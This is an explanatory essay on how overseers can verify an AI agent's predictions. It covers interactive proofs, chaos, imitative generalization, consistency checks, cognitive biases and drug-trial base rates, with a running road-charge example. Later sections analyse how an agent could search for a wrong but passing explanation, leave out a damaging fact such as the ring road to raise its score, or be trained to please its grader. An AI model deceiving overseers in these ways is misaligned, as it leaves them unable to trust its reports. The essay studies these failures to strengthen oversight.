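For exact figures, theorists found a way around the difficulty in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power asks a powerful prover a series of questions, some chosen at random, instead of reading a fixed text. The prover may lie. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) explain the best-known example, the sum-check protocol, which lets the checker confirm a sum with exponentially many terms. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented the protocol.

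The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* replaces "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with *x* + *y* − *xy*. The sum of the resulting formula's values over every combination of 0s and 1s is the number of cases in which the statement is true.

Suppose a clinic has power if the mains works (*x* = 1) or the generator works (*y* = 1). The formula is *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, and the clinic has power in three of the four cases. A dishonest prover claims that it has power in all four. The protocol exposes the lie as follows:

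1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* alone, with the two cases for *y* already added together. The true answer is *x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* = 0 and 2 when *x* = 1, a total of 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends 2*x* + 1 instead, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover must now defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 11. The true total is 6.
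3. The checker asks for a formula for *g*(5, *y*). The true answer is 5 − 4*y*. The prover sends 5 + *y*, which gives 5 and 6 and so adds up to 11 as required.
4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 3. The prover's formula gives 8. The checker works out *g*(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 and rejects the claim.

The prover passed every test until the last one. It had to replace each true formula with a false one, and the checker accepts only straight lines at each stage here. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover escapes only if the checker happens to pick that point. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, like the hours on a clock. With *m* variables, formulas of degree at most *d* in each, and a prime *p*, the chance of accepting a false total is at most:

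*m* × *d* ÷ *p*

In the clinic example with *p* = 101, that is 2 in 101. With the primes that cryptographers use, it is negligible. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a version of this guarantee.

With 20 conditions, the checker needs 20 rounds of questions instead of going through 1,048,576 cases. If the formula weights each case by its probability, the same questions can confirm a probability. Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes evaluating plans that repeat their steps. The PP-completeness result is therefore weaker evidence against oversight than it first appears, because it rules out a quick check only when the overseer cannot question the agent.

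The prover still has to compute the sum. With 40 conditions there are about a trillion cases, which a computer can go through but a person can't. With 300 there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe, so no agent could go through them one by one. Some formulas have shortcuts, but the protocol doesn't provide them.

An interactive proof also requires both sides to agree on the formula. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) describes a version in which the prover and the checker both know the formula before they start, and the checker finishes by computing its value at a random point. An overseer can't replace that step with an experiment, because the random point may give a generator a value such as 3, and a real generator can only be on or off. Nobody has a formula for a city, so the proof can only be about the agent's model of it. If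 that model leaves out the ring road, the agent can prove its total correct for the model and still be wrong about asthma in the city.

### Bathtubs and diesel cars

People often misjudge even very small systems if something in them accumulates, so an overseer can't rely on common sense to catch a missing path. Suppose a bathtub contains 100 liters of water and the drain removes 50 liters a minute. The tap runs at 75 liters a minute for four minutes, then at 25 for another four. The tub gains 25 liters a minute until the tap's flow drops, when it peaks at 200 liters. It then loses 25 liters a minute and returns to 100.

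Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave tasks like this to business students at MIT. The students saw graphs of the water flowing in and out of a tub and had to sketch how much water it held over time. This takes only arithmetic, yet many got it wrong, often by drawing the amount of water rising and falling in step with the flow. If able students make this mistake with one tub and no uncertainty, then a story about a whole city sounding right to an overseer is weak evidence that it is correct.

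The same mistake could lead an overseer to misjudge the road charge. Suppose residents buy 12,000 diesel cars a year and scrap 8,000, and the charge cuts purchases to 9,000. The number of diesels on the road then grows by 1,000 a year instead of 4,000. An overseer could wrongly accept a claim that the total will fall, or see it rising and wrongly conclude that the charge does nothing.

Feedback causes further errors. When fewer people drive, the roads are clearer, and clearer roads tempt some of them back. Say the charge would remove 20% of trips if the roads stayed as busy as before, but for every 10 trips the city loses, the clearer roads bring back 4 that would otherwise have gone too. If *x* is the final percentage lost, then:

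*x* = 20 − 0.4*x*, so *x* ≈ 14.3

A traffic count in the first week, before drivers have noticed the clearer roads, might confirm the 20%. The overseer can get these cases right without good intuition, by doing a few lines of arithmetic or running a small simulation, if the agent has stated what accumulates and what feeds back.

### Where prediction fails for the agent too

In all these cases an agent might know the right answer even if the overseer can't confirm it. In a chaotic system, however, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so neither can predict the details for long. If an error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times larger after ten days, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends equally good forecasts by only ten days. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends them by twenty. A more intelligent agent may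 measure better or use a better model, but it can't change how fast errors grow.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers an imagined plan in which an AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a series of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a series, because at some point it would pass through something chaotic. Weather is the classic example of a chaotic system. Some of the activity of neurons is also chaotic, with errors that typically grow large in less than a second. Markets and ecosystems may be chaotic too, though this is hard to prove.

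Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence therefore gives less of an advantage over long periods than over short ones. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds this only partly convincing, because the data would look the same if leaders had more charisma to make up for somewhat lower intelligence. It adds that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world also takes skill. If Barak and Edelman are even partly right, an agent's forecasts for the distant future deserve less deference than its forecasts for next week.

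Even in a chaotic system, averages can be predictable when individual events aren't. A forecaster can say that August will be warmer than April without knowing the weather on any day of either month. Similarly, nobody can say which child will have an asthma attack on a particular day ten years from now, but the number of attacks that year may still be predictable.

An agent can also bring about an effect it couldn't have foreseen in detail, if it keeps watching and correcting. A pinball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, but good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for the parts of the table where they know what it will do. A city could adjust its charge every month to keep traffic at a chosen level. The causal story for such a plan should say what the agent will measure, how quickly it can respond and how large a disturbance it can correct. The overseer can check these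 without forecasting traffic.

Each of these claims is less detailed than a full account of what will happen. No one can know that the wind will blow from the west on a certain afternoon eight years from now, so the overseer can reject a story that depends on it without examining the story's other steps.

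## Correct predictions with no explanation the overseer can check

An agent that has learned a pattern from millions of past cases may correctly state what an action will do without being able to explain why. The overseer then has no causal steps to check and must decide whether to accept the action without them.

### Refusing actions that nobody can explain

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised the simplest policy in an exchange with Christiano about informed oversight, which is to give an action a low score if the overseer can't understand the rationale for it. The agent could then do no better than its overseer, but Dai thought this was acceptable because the overseer in Christiano's training scheme becomes more capable over time by using copies of the agent. If that wasn't enough, Dai suggested, the agent could write an explanation for each action, which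 the overseer could use as a hint.

Christiano's answer assumes that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. He thought such regularities might be an important part of how people act intelligently. Aspirin is an example from medicine that supports this view. Doctors gave it to patients for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and fever, and a rule against unexplained drugs would have denied it to patients until then. But doctors could see within hours whether a patient's fever had come down, so the history of aspirin is a good argument against demanding an explanation when results come quickly, and a weaker one when the overseer has to approve the action before seeing any results.

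Christiano also doubted that hints would be enough, since an agent's knowledge can come from complicated regularities in its training data. Whether this is a problem depends on what the agent has learned. A chemist, for example, can test a catalyst as soon as the agent names it. Christiano gave linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, as a method that probably contains no knowledge its user lacks, even though running it is far easier than choosing the numbers by hand. A user can read a formula with five numbers, but a large neural network may spread what it has learned over billions of numbers, and nobody knows in general how to turn those into a hint.

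Dai expected a more capable overseer to come to understand the agent's reasons. Christiano replied that this might happen only once the agent was much more capable too, and by then it would know of further actions that work for even more obscure reasons. This is his least certain premise, because it assumes that people will keep finding out what works faster than they find out why, which may not hold if AI systems also get better at explaining networks. If he is right, a developer who refuses unexplained actions always gives up some of what its agent knows, and risks falling behind developers who allow them.

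Dai then suggested a looser standard. The overseer would only have to see that the action is good, without being able to give a reason, and the agent could explain the action by pointing to its past results. Christiano objected that accepting past results as an explanation brings back the original danger, because the agent may know why an action that looked good wasn't. Giving the overseer all the agent's training data would help, but the overseer might still be unable to learn as much from it as the agent had.

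Dai next suggested that overseers ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Overseers would sometimes approve actions with bad effects they hadn't foreseen, but people who make their own decisions also miss bad effects. Christiano thought the situations differ because people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works. They lack that understanding when they make a lucky guess or use a very powerful search, and he found powerful searches frightening for that reason.

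Dai gave a good counterexample in which someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various ways to protect a network. One of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" even during an attack, so the person thinks the method works and uses it more. Nobody meant to deceive, and no AI was involved. Christiano had already conceded much of this when he wrote that reasoning from what worked before carries the same risk, but that an overseer who never reasons this way gives up too much.

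His other objection was that the policy has no clear meaning. Every action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so "accept only actions we understand" would either rule out everything or leave the overseer to decide case by case which gaps matter. This objection is convincing if the overseer has to understand an action completely, but much less so if the agent has stated one effect. An overseer can refuse to believe that a road charge will reduce asthma admissions until someone supplies a causal story with testable links. That rule is clear enough to apply, although it doesn't cover the charge's other effects.

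The policy makes sense as a rule about evidence for a stated effect, but it discards every true prediction that comes without a reason. How serious that loss is depends on whether the overseer has another way to tell that a prediction is true.

### A hurricane model trusted for its record

The US National Hurricane Center now relies on forecasts that nobody can fully explain. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) explains that traditional models calculate a storm's future from the laws of physics, while newer AI models extrapolate from historical data. Google DeepMind trained its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

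WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). That is about as much progress as the field usually makes in a decade. The model divides the world into squares 28 kilometers across, far coarser than the specialized models use, although meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength requires a very detailed picture of the air around its core. A smaller version with 111-kilometer squares also does well. Google DeepMind writes that this success with coarse data surprised scientists and that fully understanding it "remains an open research question".

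The center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. That year it helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

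Averages over many storms are better evidence than famous successes. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. On storm tracks, the model beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, and it also beat them at most ranges in 2025. On storm strength it only kept pace with them, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The center's forecasters can consult the model before issuing their own forecast, so on average their tracks would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

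Forecasters can trust the model without a causal story because they soon find out whether it was right. Suppose an overseer wants to tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. If the forecasts are independent, the overseer needs about 180 from each before the expected gap of 10 points is twice its standard error:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 180 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 180) = 0.05

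Collecting the results of 180 forecasts takes about six months for someone who makes one five-day forecast a day, and 25 years for someone who makes one ten-year forecast a month. Hurricane forecasters need more than 180 because forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, but they get new ones several times a day throughout the season. They can also compare a new model with the old ones before anyone relies on it, so its early mistakes do no harm.

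A model's good record on one kind of prediction is weak evidence that it will do well on others. Lowry notes that the European weather center's AI model was very promising on storm tracks in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess based on past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models in general have tended to underestimate storm strength. Someone who had seen only the track forecasts would have trusted the European model too much. The error came to light because forecasters measure storm strength as well as position. In August 2026 the European center introduced a correction, which cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

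A hurricane also takes the same course whatever anyone predicts, so forecasters never have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. An overseer scoring a claim about an action's effect has to estimate what would have happened without the action.

Christiano considered how far a record can support claims that nobody is able to check. He took the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who wrote down many formulas without proofs. Suppose other mathematicians prove a thousand formulas from such a source and find no mistakes. They may start to trust the source about formulas that they can't prove. But two hypotheses fit the record:

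- The source is always right.
- The source is right only in cases that people can check.

Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the record isn't evidence for one over the other. Anyone who thought the first was nine times as likely before the thousand proofs should still think so afterwards. The trust in unproved formulas comes from the starting odds. Christiano thought it reasonable to start by favoring the simpler hypothesis. Dai worried that this could leave the probability close to 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relied on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that being right only in checked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless the source was actively working toward a harmful end.

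The second hypothesis is far-fetched for a weather model, because forecasters check all its storm tracks and the model has no goal that depends on where a hurricane lands. It is much more plausible for an agent that can tell a five-day claim from a ten-year one and was rewarded in training for the claims people could score. Such an agent might make accurate claims about next week but merely persuasive ones about the next decade, even if it never planned to deceive anyone.

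### Putting what the agent has learned into words

If a record isn't available, the overseer can try to extract the agent's knowledge in a form that people can use. Christiano proposed a way to do this, and Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who later founded the evaluation organization METR, explained it in 2021 under the name "imitative generalization". Developers use AI to search for a written hypothesis that helps people make the predictions, instead of training a network to make them.

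Barnes illustrated the idea with photographs of dogs. A network that learns from pictures of huskies in the snow may learn to recognize the snow, and then get a husky on a lawn wrong. Suppose there are 20 labeled photographs, ten of huskies on snow and ten of greyhounds on grass. (The numbers here are invented.) The method goes like this:

1. An AI proposes a hypothesis in plain language.
2. People judge how likely the hypothesis was before they saw any of the photographs. This is its prior.
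3. People use the hypothesis to predict the label of each photograph, giving a probability. Multiplying the probabilities they gave to the correct labels gives the hypothesis's fit to the data.
4. The prior times the fit is the hypothesis's score. The AI keeps searching for a hypothesis with a higher score.
5. People use the best hypothesis to label new photographs.

In symbols, the search looks for the hypothesis *z* that maximizes

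P(*z*) × P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *z*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*₂, *z*) × …

where each *x* is a photograph, each *y* is its correct label, and all the probabilities are people's own. The table compares three hypotheses. People who use the snow are 99% sure of each correct label, and people who use the dogs' looks are 95% sure.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The huskies are the dogs on snow | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.00008 |
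| Huskies have thick coats and look like wolves; greyhounds are thin and smooth | 1 in 100 | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| A list of the 20 correct labels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The snow fits the photographs better than the dogs' looks do, so a method based only on fit would choose the snow. People know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground it stands on, and with that prior the dogs' looks score about 44 times as high as the snow. People therefore label the husky on the lawn correctly. The list of labels fits perfectly, but its prior is tiny because there are about a million ways to label 20 photographs with two breeds. The list is also useless for labeling a new photograph.

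People are too slow to score millions of hypotheses, so in practice one network would learn to imitate their priors and another to imitate their predictions. Overseers could still check the second network on new photographs, because a person given the hypothesis can label any of them. With ordinary training, overseers could check the network only on photographs whose labels they already knew.

For the road charge, the known cases would be cities that have changed their traffic rules, and the hypothesis would be an account of how traffic, pollution and asthma affect one another. People would use it to predict what a charge would do in a new city. They would have something close to a causal explanation, even though the agent started with only a pattern in the records. But if none of the known cities had an estate beside its ring road, people could not learn from the data how much that matters,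 and their prediction would depend on what they already believed.

The main difficulty is the length of the hypothesis. Suppose there are 200 photographs instead of 20, again with every husky on snow. The snow hypothesis now fits almost 4,000 times as well as the short description of the dogs, so it is favored by a factor of about 38 despite its lower prior. For the description to be favored instead, it needs enough detail about ears, tails and muzzles that people who use it are nearly as sure of each label as those who use the snow hypothesis. A page or two might be enough for dogs. Nobody knows how long a description of what WeatherNext Cyclones learned from 20 terabytes of data would have to be, but it could easily be more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

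People can't assign a sensible prior to a text they haven't read. They could split it up and have AI assistants summarize the parts or argue about them, but then they have to trust the assistants. A long text could contain a table of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. Someone who followed the instructions would in effect run the original network by hand, and would understand its predictions no better than before. A text written to get a high score might also persuade its readers of something false. If people keep the text short to avoid these problems, they lose whatever knowledge doesn't fit, which was Christiano's complaint about refusing unexplained actions.

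### Checking predictions against one another

An overseer who can't tell whether any single prediction is true can sometimes tell that a set of them can't all be. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed in 2023 to test AI systems this way when people are unable to grade the answers. For instance, an agent's forecasts about the road charge have to satisfy rules like these:

- The probability that admissions fall and the probability that they don't must add up to 100%.
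- A fall of at least 100 admissions can't be more likely than a fall of at least 50.
- The probability that the city keeps the charge and admissions fall must equal the probability that it keeps the charge, times the probability that admissions fall if it does.

If the agent gives 70% for the city keeping the charge and 50% for a fall if the city does, it must give 35% for both happening. If it gives 20%, at least one of the three figures is wrong. The overseer can check this in a minute without knowing anything about asthma.

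Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found contradictions even in systems that were better than people at their task. A chess engine gave opposite verdicts on positions that are equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history. GPT-4 is an old model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current forecasters, but the chess result shows that even a highly skilled system can contradict itself.

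In later work, Paleka and other colleagues measured how serious a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60% chance that admissions will fall and a 60% chance that they won't, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if admissions fall and one that pays a dollar if they don't. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1, and makes 20 cents whatever happens.

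Removing a contradiction can also make forecasts more accurate. The Brier score measures error by squaring the gap between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Whichever way admissions go, the two forecasts of 60% have a total error of

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces this to 0.50. The improvement is certain but small, and the new forecasts don't help anyone decide about the charge.

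Paleka and colleagues automatically generated sets of related questions, tested whether language models answered them consistently, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, so an overseer could use consistency as a surrogate for accuracy years before the outcomes are known. Like other surrogates, it may stop working once someone optimizes for it. Training an agent to avoid contradictions could make its predictions more consistent without making them more accurate.

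An overseer checking for consistency in this sense should compare predictions that the agent made with the same information. Forecasts made at different times can differ because new measurements have come in, so a consistent agent's forecasts may still change over time. Lowry reports that when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model's forecasts at first varied erratically from one run to the next, but its track errors were much lower than any competitor's. The hurricane center's forecasters change their forecasts more gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because people planning an evacuation need a stable forecast.

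A set of forecasts must pass these checks to be right, but it can pass them and still be wrong, because an agent can answer every question consistently from a single false picture of the world. If its model of the city leaves out the ring road, its forecasts for car trips, exhaust, air quality and asthma can all agree. The overseer could then ask a thousand related questions and find no contradiction, even if the charge raises admissions.

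## How a plausible but wrong explanation passes a check

An agent's causal explanation for its prediction can pass the overseer's check and still be wrong. How much the overseer should trust an explanation that passes depends on how often wrong ones also pass.

### What a pass is worth

In an invented example, an overseer checks 1,000 causal stories, of which 800 are right. The check passes 95% of the right stories and 10% of the wrong ones. That lets through 760 right stories and 20 wrong ones, so a story that passes has a 97% chance of being right (760 ÷ 780). If the check instead passes 60% of the wrong stories, 120 of them get through, and the chance falls to 86% (760 ÷ 880).

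Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right stories ÷ pass rate of wrong stories)

The odds that a story is right start at 4 to 1. Passing the strict check multiplies them by 9.5, and passing the lax one multiplies them by about 1.6. If a check passed right and wrong stories equally often, a pass would leave the odds unchanged and the overseer would learn nothing from it, even if the check looked thorough. If the strict check passed every right story, confidence in an accepted story would rise only from 97.4% to 97.6%. Halving the share of wrong stories that pass would raise it to 98.7%, which cuts the errors among accepted stories in half.

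The starting odds matter as well:

| Stories that are right before the check | 10% of wrong stories pass | 60% of wrong stories pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 10% | 51% | 15% |

Overseers seldom know how often wrong stories get past them, because a wrong story that passes looks like a right one until the effect fails to appear. They can estimate the rate by planting stories they know to be wrong. If 5 out of 50 planted stories pass, the best estimate is 10%, although the true rate could easily be from 4% to 21%. The estimate applies only to wrong stories that resemble the planted ones. A story planted by reversing one link in a true one is probably easier to catch than a wrong story that an agent found persuasive enough to submit.

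### How detail persuades

A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause:

P(cause and effect) ≤ P(effect)

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people's forecasts respect this rule in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

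Professionals did no better. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts who forecast for a living. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. (All these averages are geometric means, which keep a few large guesses from dominating.)

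The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody in the first group could have taken it to mean "a break but no invasion". But using separate groups also allows a more charitable reading. People who read about an invasion of Poland learned of a way a break could happen that the others may not have considered, and they could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break from any cause. If so, the forecasters in the first group lacked imagination, and the second group made no error of logic. An overseer who reads an agent's causal story is in the second group's position, and is right to think the effect more likely if the story describes a real way it could happen that the overseer had missed.

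Another experiment rules out this excuse, because the same people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, the share who made the error fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks, not merely from the extra detail.

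In another experiment, students ranked what the police might conclude about a secretive businessman. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that option added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to raise the ranking in this way if the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. An agent's most useful causal stories have the same three features, since an overseer most needs help with paths they would not have thought of. The overseer therefore can't avoid the bias by ignoring stories with these features.

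Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make a plan's success look too likely compared with its failure. People can easily imagine a plan succeeding through a series of steps that each seem probable, but few imagine all of the many improbable ways it could fail, such as a new mayor, a detour or a fleet of old buses.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that they became more confident afterwards that it was true. Hirt and Markman call this the explanation bias. Koehler proposes that people who explain something temporarily assume it is true and, while judging how well it fits the evidence, interpret evidence and look for more in ways that favor the assumption over its rivals. Being given an explanation has a similar effect, according to Tešić and Hahn, and people are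 more likely to believe a simple explanation.

This is a problem for an overseer because checking each link in a story means assuming that the earlier links hold. The method is logically sound, but if Koehler is right, using it can make the whole story seem more likely than the evidence warrants. An overseer can guard against this by writing down a probability for the effect before reading the story. After checking the links, they can also assume that the effect didn't happen and try to explain why.

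### Mechanisms that fail in patients

Medicine has a long record of what happens to well-supported causal stories. A company that starts testing a drug in people usually has an account of how the drug acts on the body and why that should help, along with evidence from laboratory work and animals. Most such drugs still fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that got through each stage between 2014 and 2023:

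| Stage | Share that pass |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly a test of safety | 47% |
| Phase II, usually the first real test of whether the drug works | 28% |
| Phase III, larger trials | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 92% |

Multiplying these together gives a new drug a 6.7% chance of reaching patients. The figure is closer to 10% in other datasets, and it has not improved in half a century. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications and found average failure rates of about 90% in the 1960s and 91% in the 2010s.

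A drug can fail even when the explanation behind it is right. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biology, meaning the drug didn't work, wasn't safe or didn't behave in the body as it should. The rest failed for commercial or undisclosed reasons. Several of the researchers belong to organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, which gives them an interest in the finding, though they registered their method in advance. By their figures, roughly 70 of every 100 drugs that enter trials fail for biological reasons. Some of those drugs had the effect their developers predicted but also caused harm, like the heart drugs in CAST.

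A drug is more likely to succeed when there is better evidence that its target affects the disease. A drug typically acts on one protein, and some people are born with a variant of the gene for that protein. If they get the disease more or less often than others, that is rough evidence in humans for the link. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as pairs without it. The figure rose to 3.7 times for evidence from inherited diseases, where researchers can usually be more certain which gene is responsible. Genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III, where trials test whether the drug works.

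Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, repeated the analysis with their own software and got 2.72. The figure was 2.92 with a curated public dataset of trials, but 1.52 when they pooled several public sources. They attribute most of the difference to the pooled sources' broad and imprecise records of which disease each drug was for. The benefit of genetic evidence is well established, but its estimated size depends on the quality of the records.

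A drug with genetic support still usually fails. If 10% of all candidates succeed, 5% have genetic support, and those with support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without, then about 24% succeed with support and 9% without it. If genetic support is used as a check, about 12% of the drugs that will succeed pass, compared with about 4% of those that will fail. A pass therefore nearly triples the odds of success, but a company that required one would reject most of the drugs that would succeed.

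Minikel and colleagues also had to ignore whether a variant makes a gene more or less active, because most datasets don't record it. A drug could therefore count as supported even if it changed the protein's activity in the wrong direction. Even a confirmed link may not lead to a working treatment. Before 2020, broad genetic surveys had associated 217 genes with type 2 diabetes, but only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug that had no stronger genetic evidence behind it.

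AI has so far helped more to make drugs safe than to choose the right mechanism. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports on 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials by 2023. Nearly 90% of those that finished phase I passed it, compared with 40–65% historically, but in phase II they did no better than other drugs. Most of the 75 were still in trials, so the phase II result is based on very few molecules, and newer systems may do better.

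These rates suggest that an overseer should start from a figure lower than the 80% in the opening example when an agent proposes to intervene in something as poorly understood as the human body. Experts chose each of these drugs and checked the explanation of how it would work before the first trial, yet about one in ten succeeded. The overseer should start from a much higher figure for an agent that fixes servers, because engineers built the system and can test a change on a copy.

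### Searching for a story that passes

A check's pass rate describes one wrong story taken at random. An agent that can choose among many wrong stories does much better. Suppose a check passes only 2% of wrong stories, and an agent with a false claim to support can search through 100 of them. If the stories pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The overseer sees only the story that passed. Suppose again that 80% of the agent's claims are true, and that stories for true claims pass 95% of the time. An overseer who knows that a wrong story has a 2% chance of passing, but not that the agent searched for one that passes, will be 99.5% confident in a claim whose story passes. The correct figure is 81%, barely above the 80% before the check.

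If the 100 stories are variations on one idea, they tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes is lower. A stricter check also lowers that chance, but the agent can offset this by searching more stories. A check that passes one wrong story in 1,000 has a 10% chance of passing at least one if the agent searches 100 stories, and a 63% chance if it searches 1,000.

If an agent submits one explanation after another, the overseer can count the attempts. But an agent that has learned to predict what the overseer will accept can search for a passing explanation before it submits anything. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that training can also select for explanations that pass, even if the agent never compares explanations or intends to deceive. Similarly, a scientist who tries twenty analyses and publishes the one that worked may sincerely believe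 the result.

The best protection is evidence that the agent did not use to choose its story. The agent may have picked a wrong story about the road charge because it fits last year's traffic counts, but that fit gives the story no special advantage in predicting next month's counts. The overseer can have the agent commit to its story, with figures for each link, and only then decide which link to measure.

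### What an agent gains by leaving things out

Often the easiest way to make a wrong explanation pass a check is to leave out the fact that would undermine it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* analyzes a scheme Christiano suggested, in which the agent's reward is the overseer's score for the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. This scheme has a problem when a good explanation would lower the overseer's score.

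Suppose the overseer would give the road charge 9 points without knowing about the ring road and 3 after hearing about it. Suppose also that a full explanation earns a bonus of 4 points. The agent then gets 7 points if it mentions the ring road and 9 if it doesn't. With a bonus of more than 6, the agent would score higher by mentioning the ring road, but it could then also score higher for a bad action with a lot to disclose than for a good one with very little.

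Saunders proposes that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, using everything it has learned from earlier explanations. The bonus rewards only information that is new to the overseer. The first time the agent proposes the charge and explains the problem with the ring road, it gets 9 + 4 = 13 points. The next time, the overseer knows to ask about ring roads, so the same proposal gets 3 points and no bonus. The agent never loses points by explaining, as long as it treats each proposal as a separate task and doesn't withhold explanations to protect later rewards.

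The scheme deliberately gives a bad action full marks once, so it suits training exercises better than decisions about real cities. Saunders also points out that each kind of explanation earns its bonus only once, which makes explaining harder to learn. An agent may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy for some time before it can explain the strategy well, and until then the overseer can't detect the problem. The overseer also has to learn something about a whole class of actions from each explanation. If the lesson applies only to one city's ring road, the agent can do the same thing in another city.

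Christiano considered what explanations would have to contain if the agent chose them purely to be compelling. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, he defines a good action as one he would judge good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Such an explanation has to include whatever background the listener needs to understand its unfamiliar ideas, and it has to cover the evidence against its conclusion, so it reads more like a debate. For the road charge, it would need to compare the charge with, say, cleaner buses or better asthma care, and describe what happens on the ring road.

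The overseer could reward a different agent for each part of the explanation, including one for finding objections, which is the idea behind critics and debate. Christiano left open whether this would be enough, or whether an AI can reach conclusions that it can't convincingly justify to someone else. He proposed testing this with people. Experts who care only about their reward would try to persuade a judge who doesn't know the field, and researchers would compare the judge's answers with the experts' own. He warned that human experts might be too polite, or too bad at deception, to be a fair stand-in for AI.

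### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

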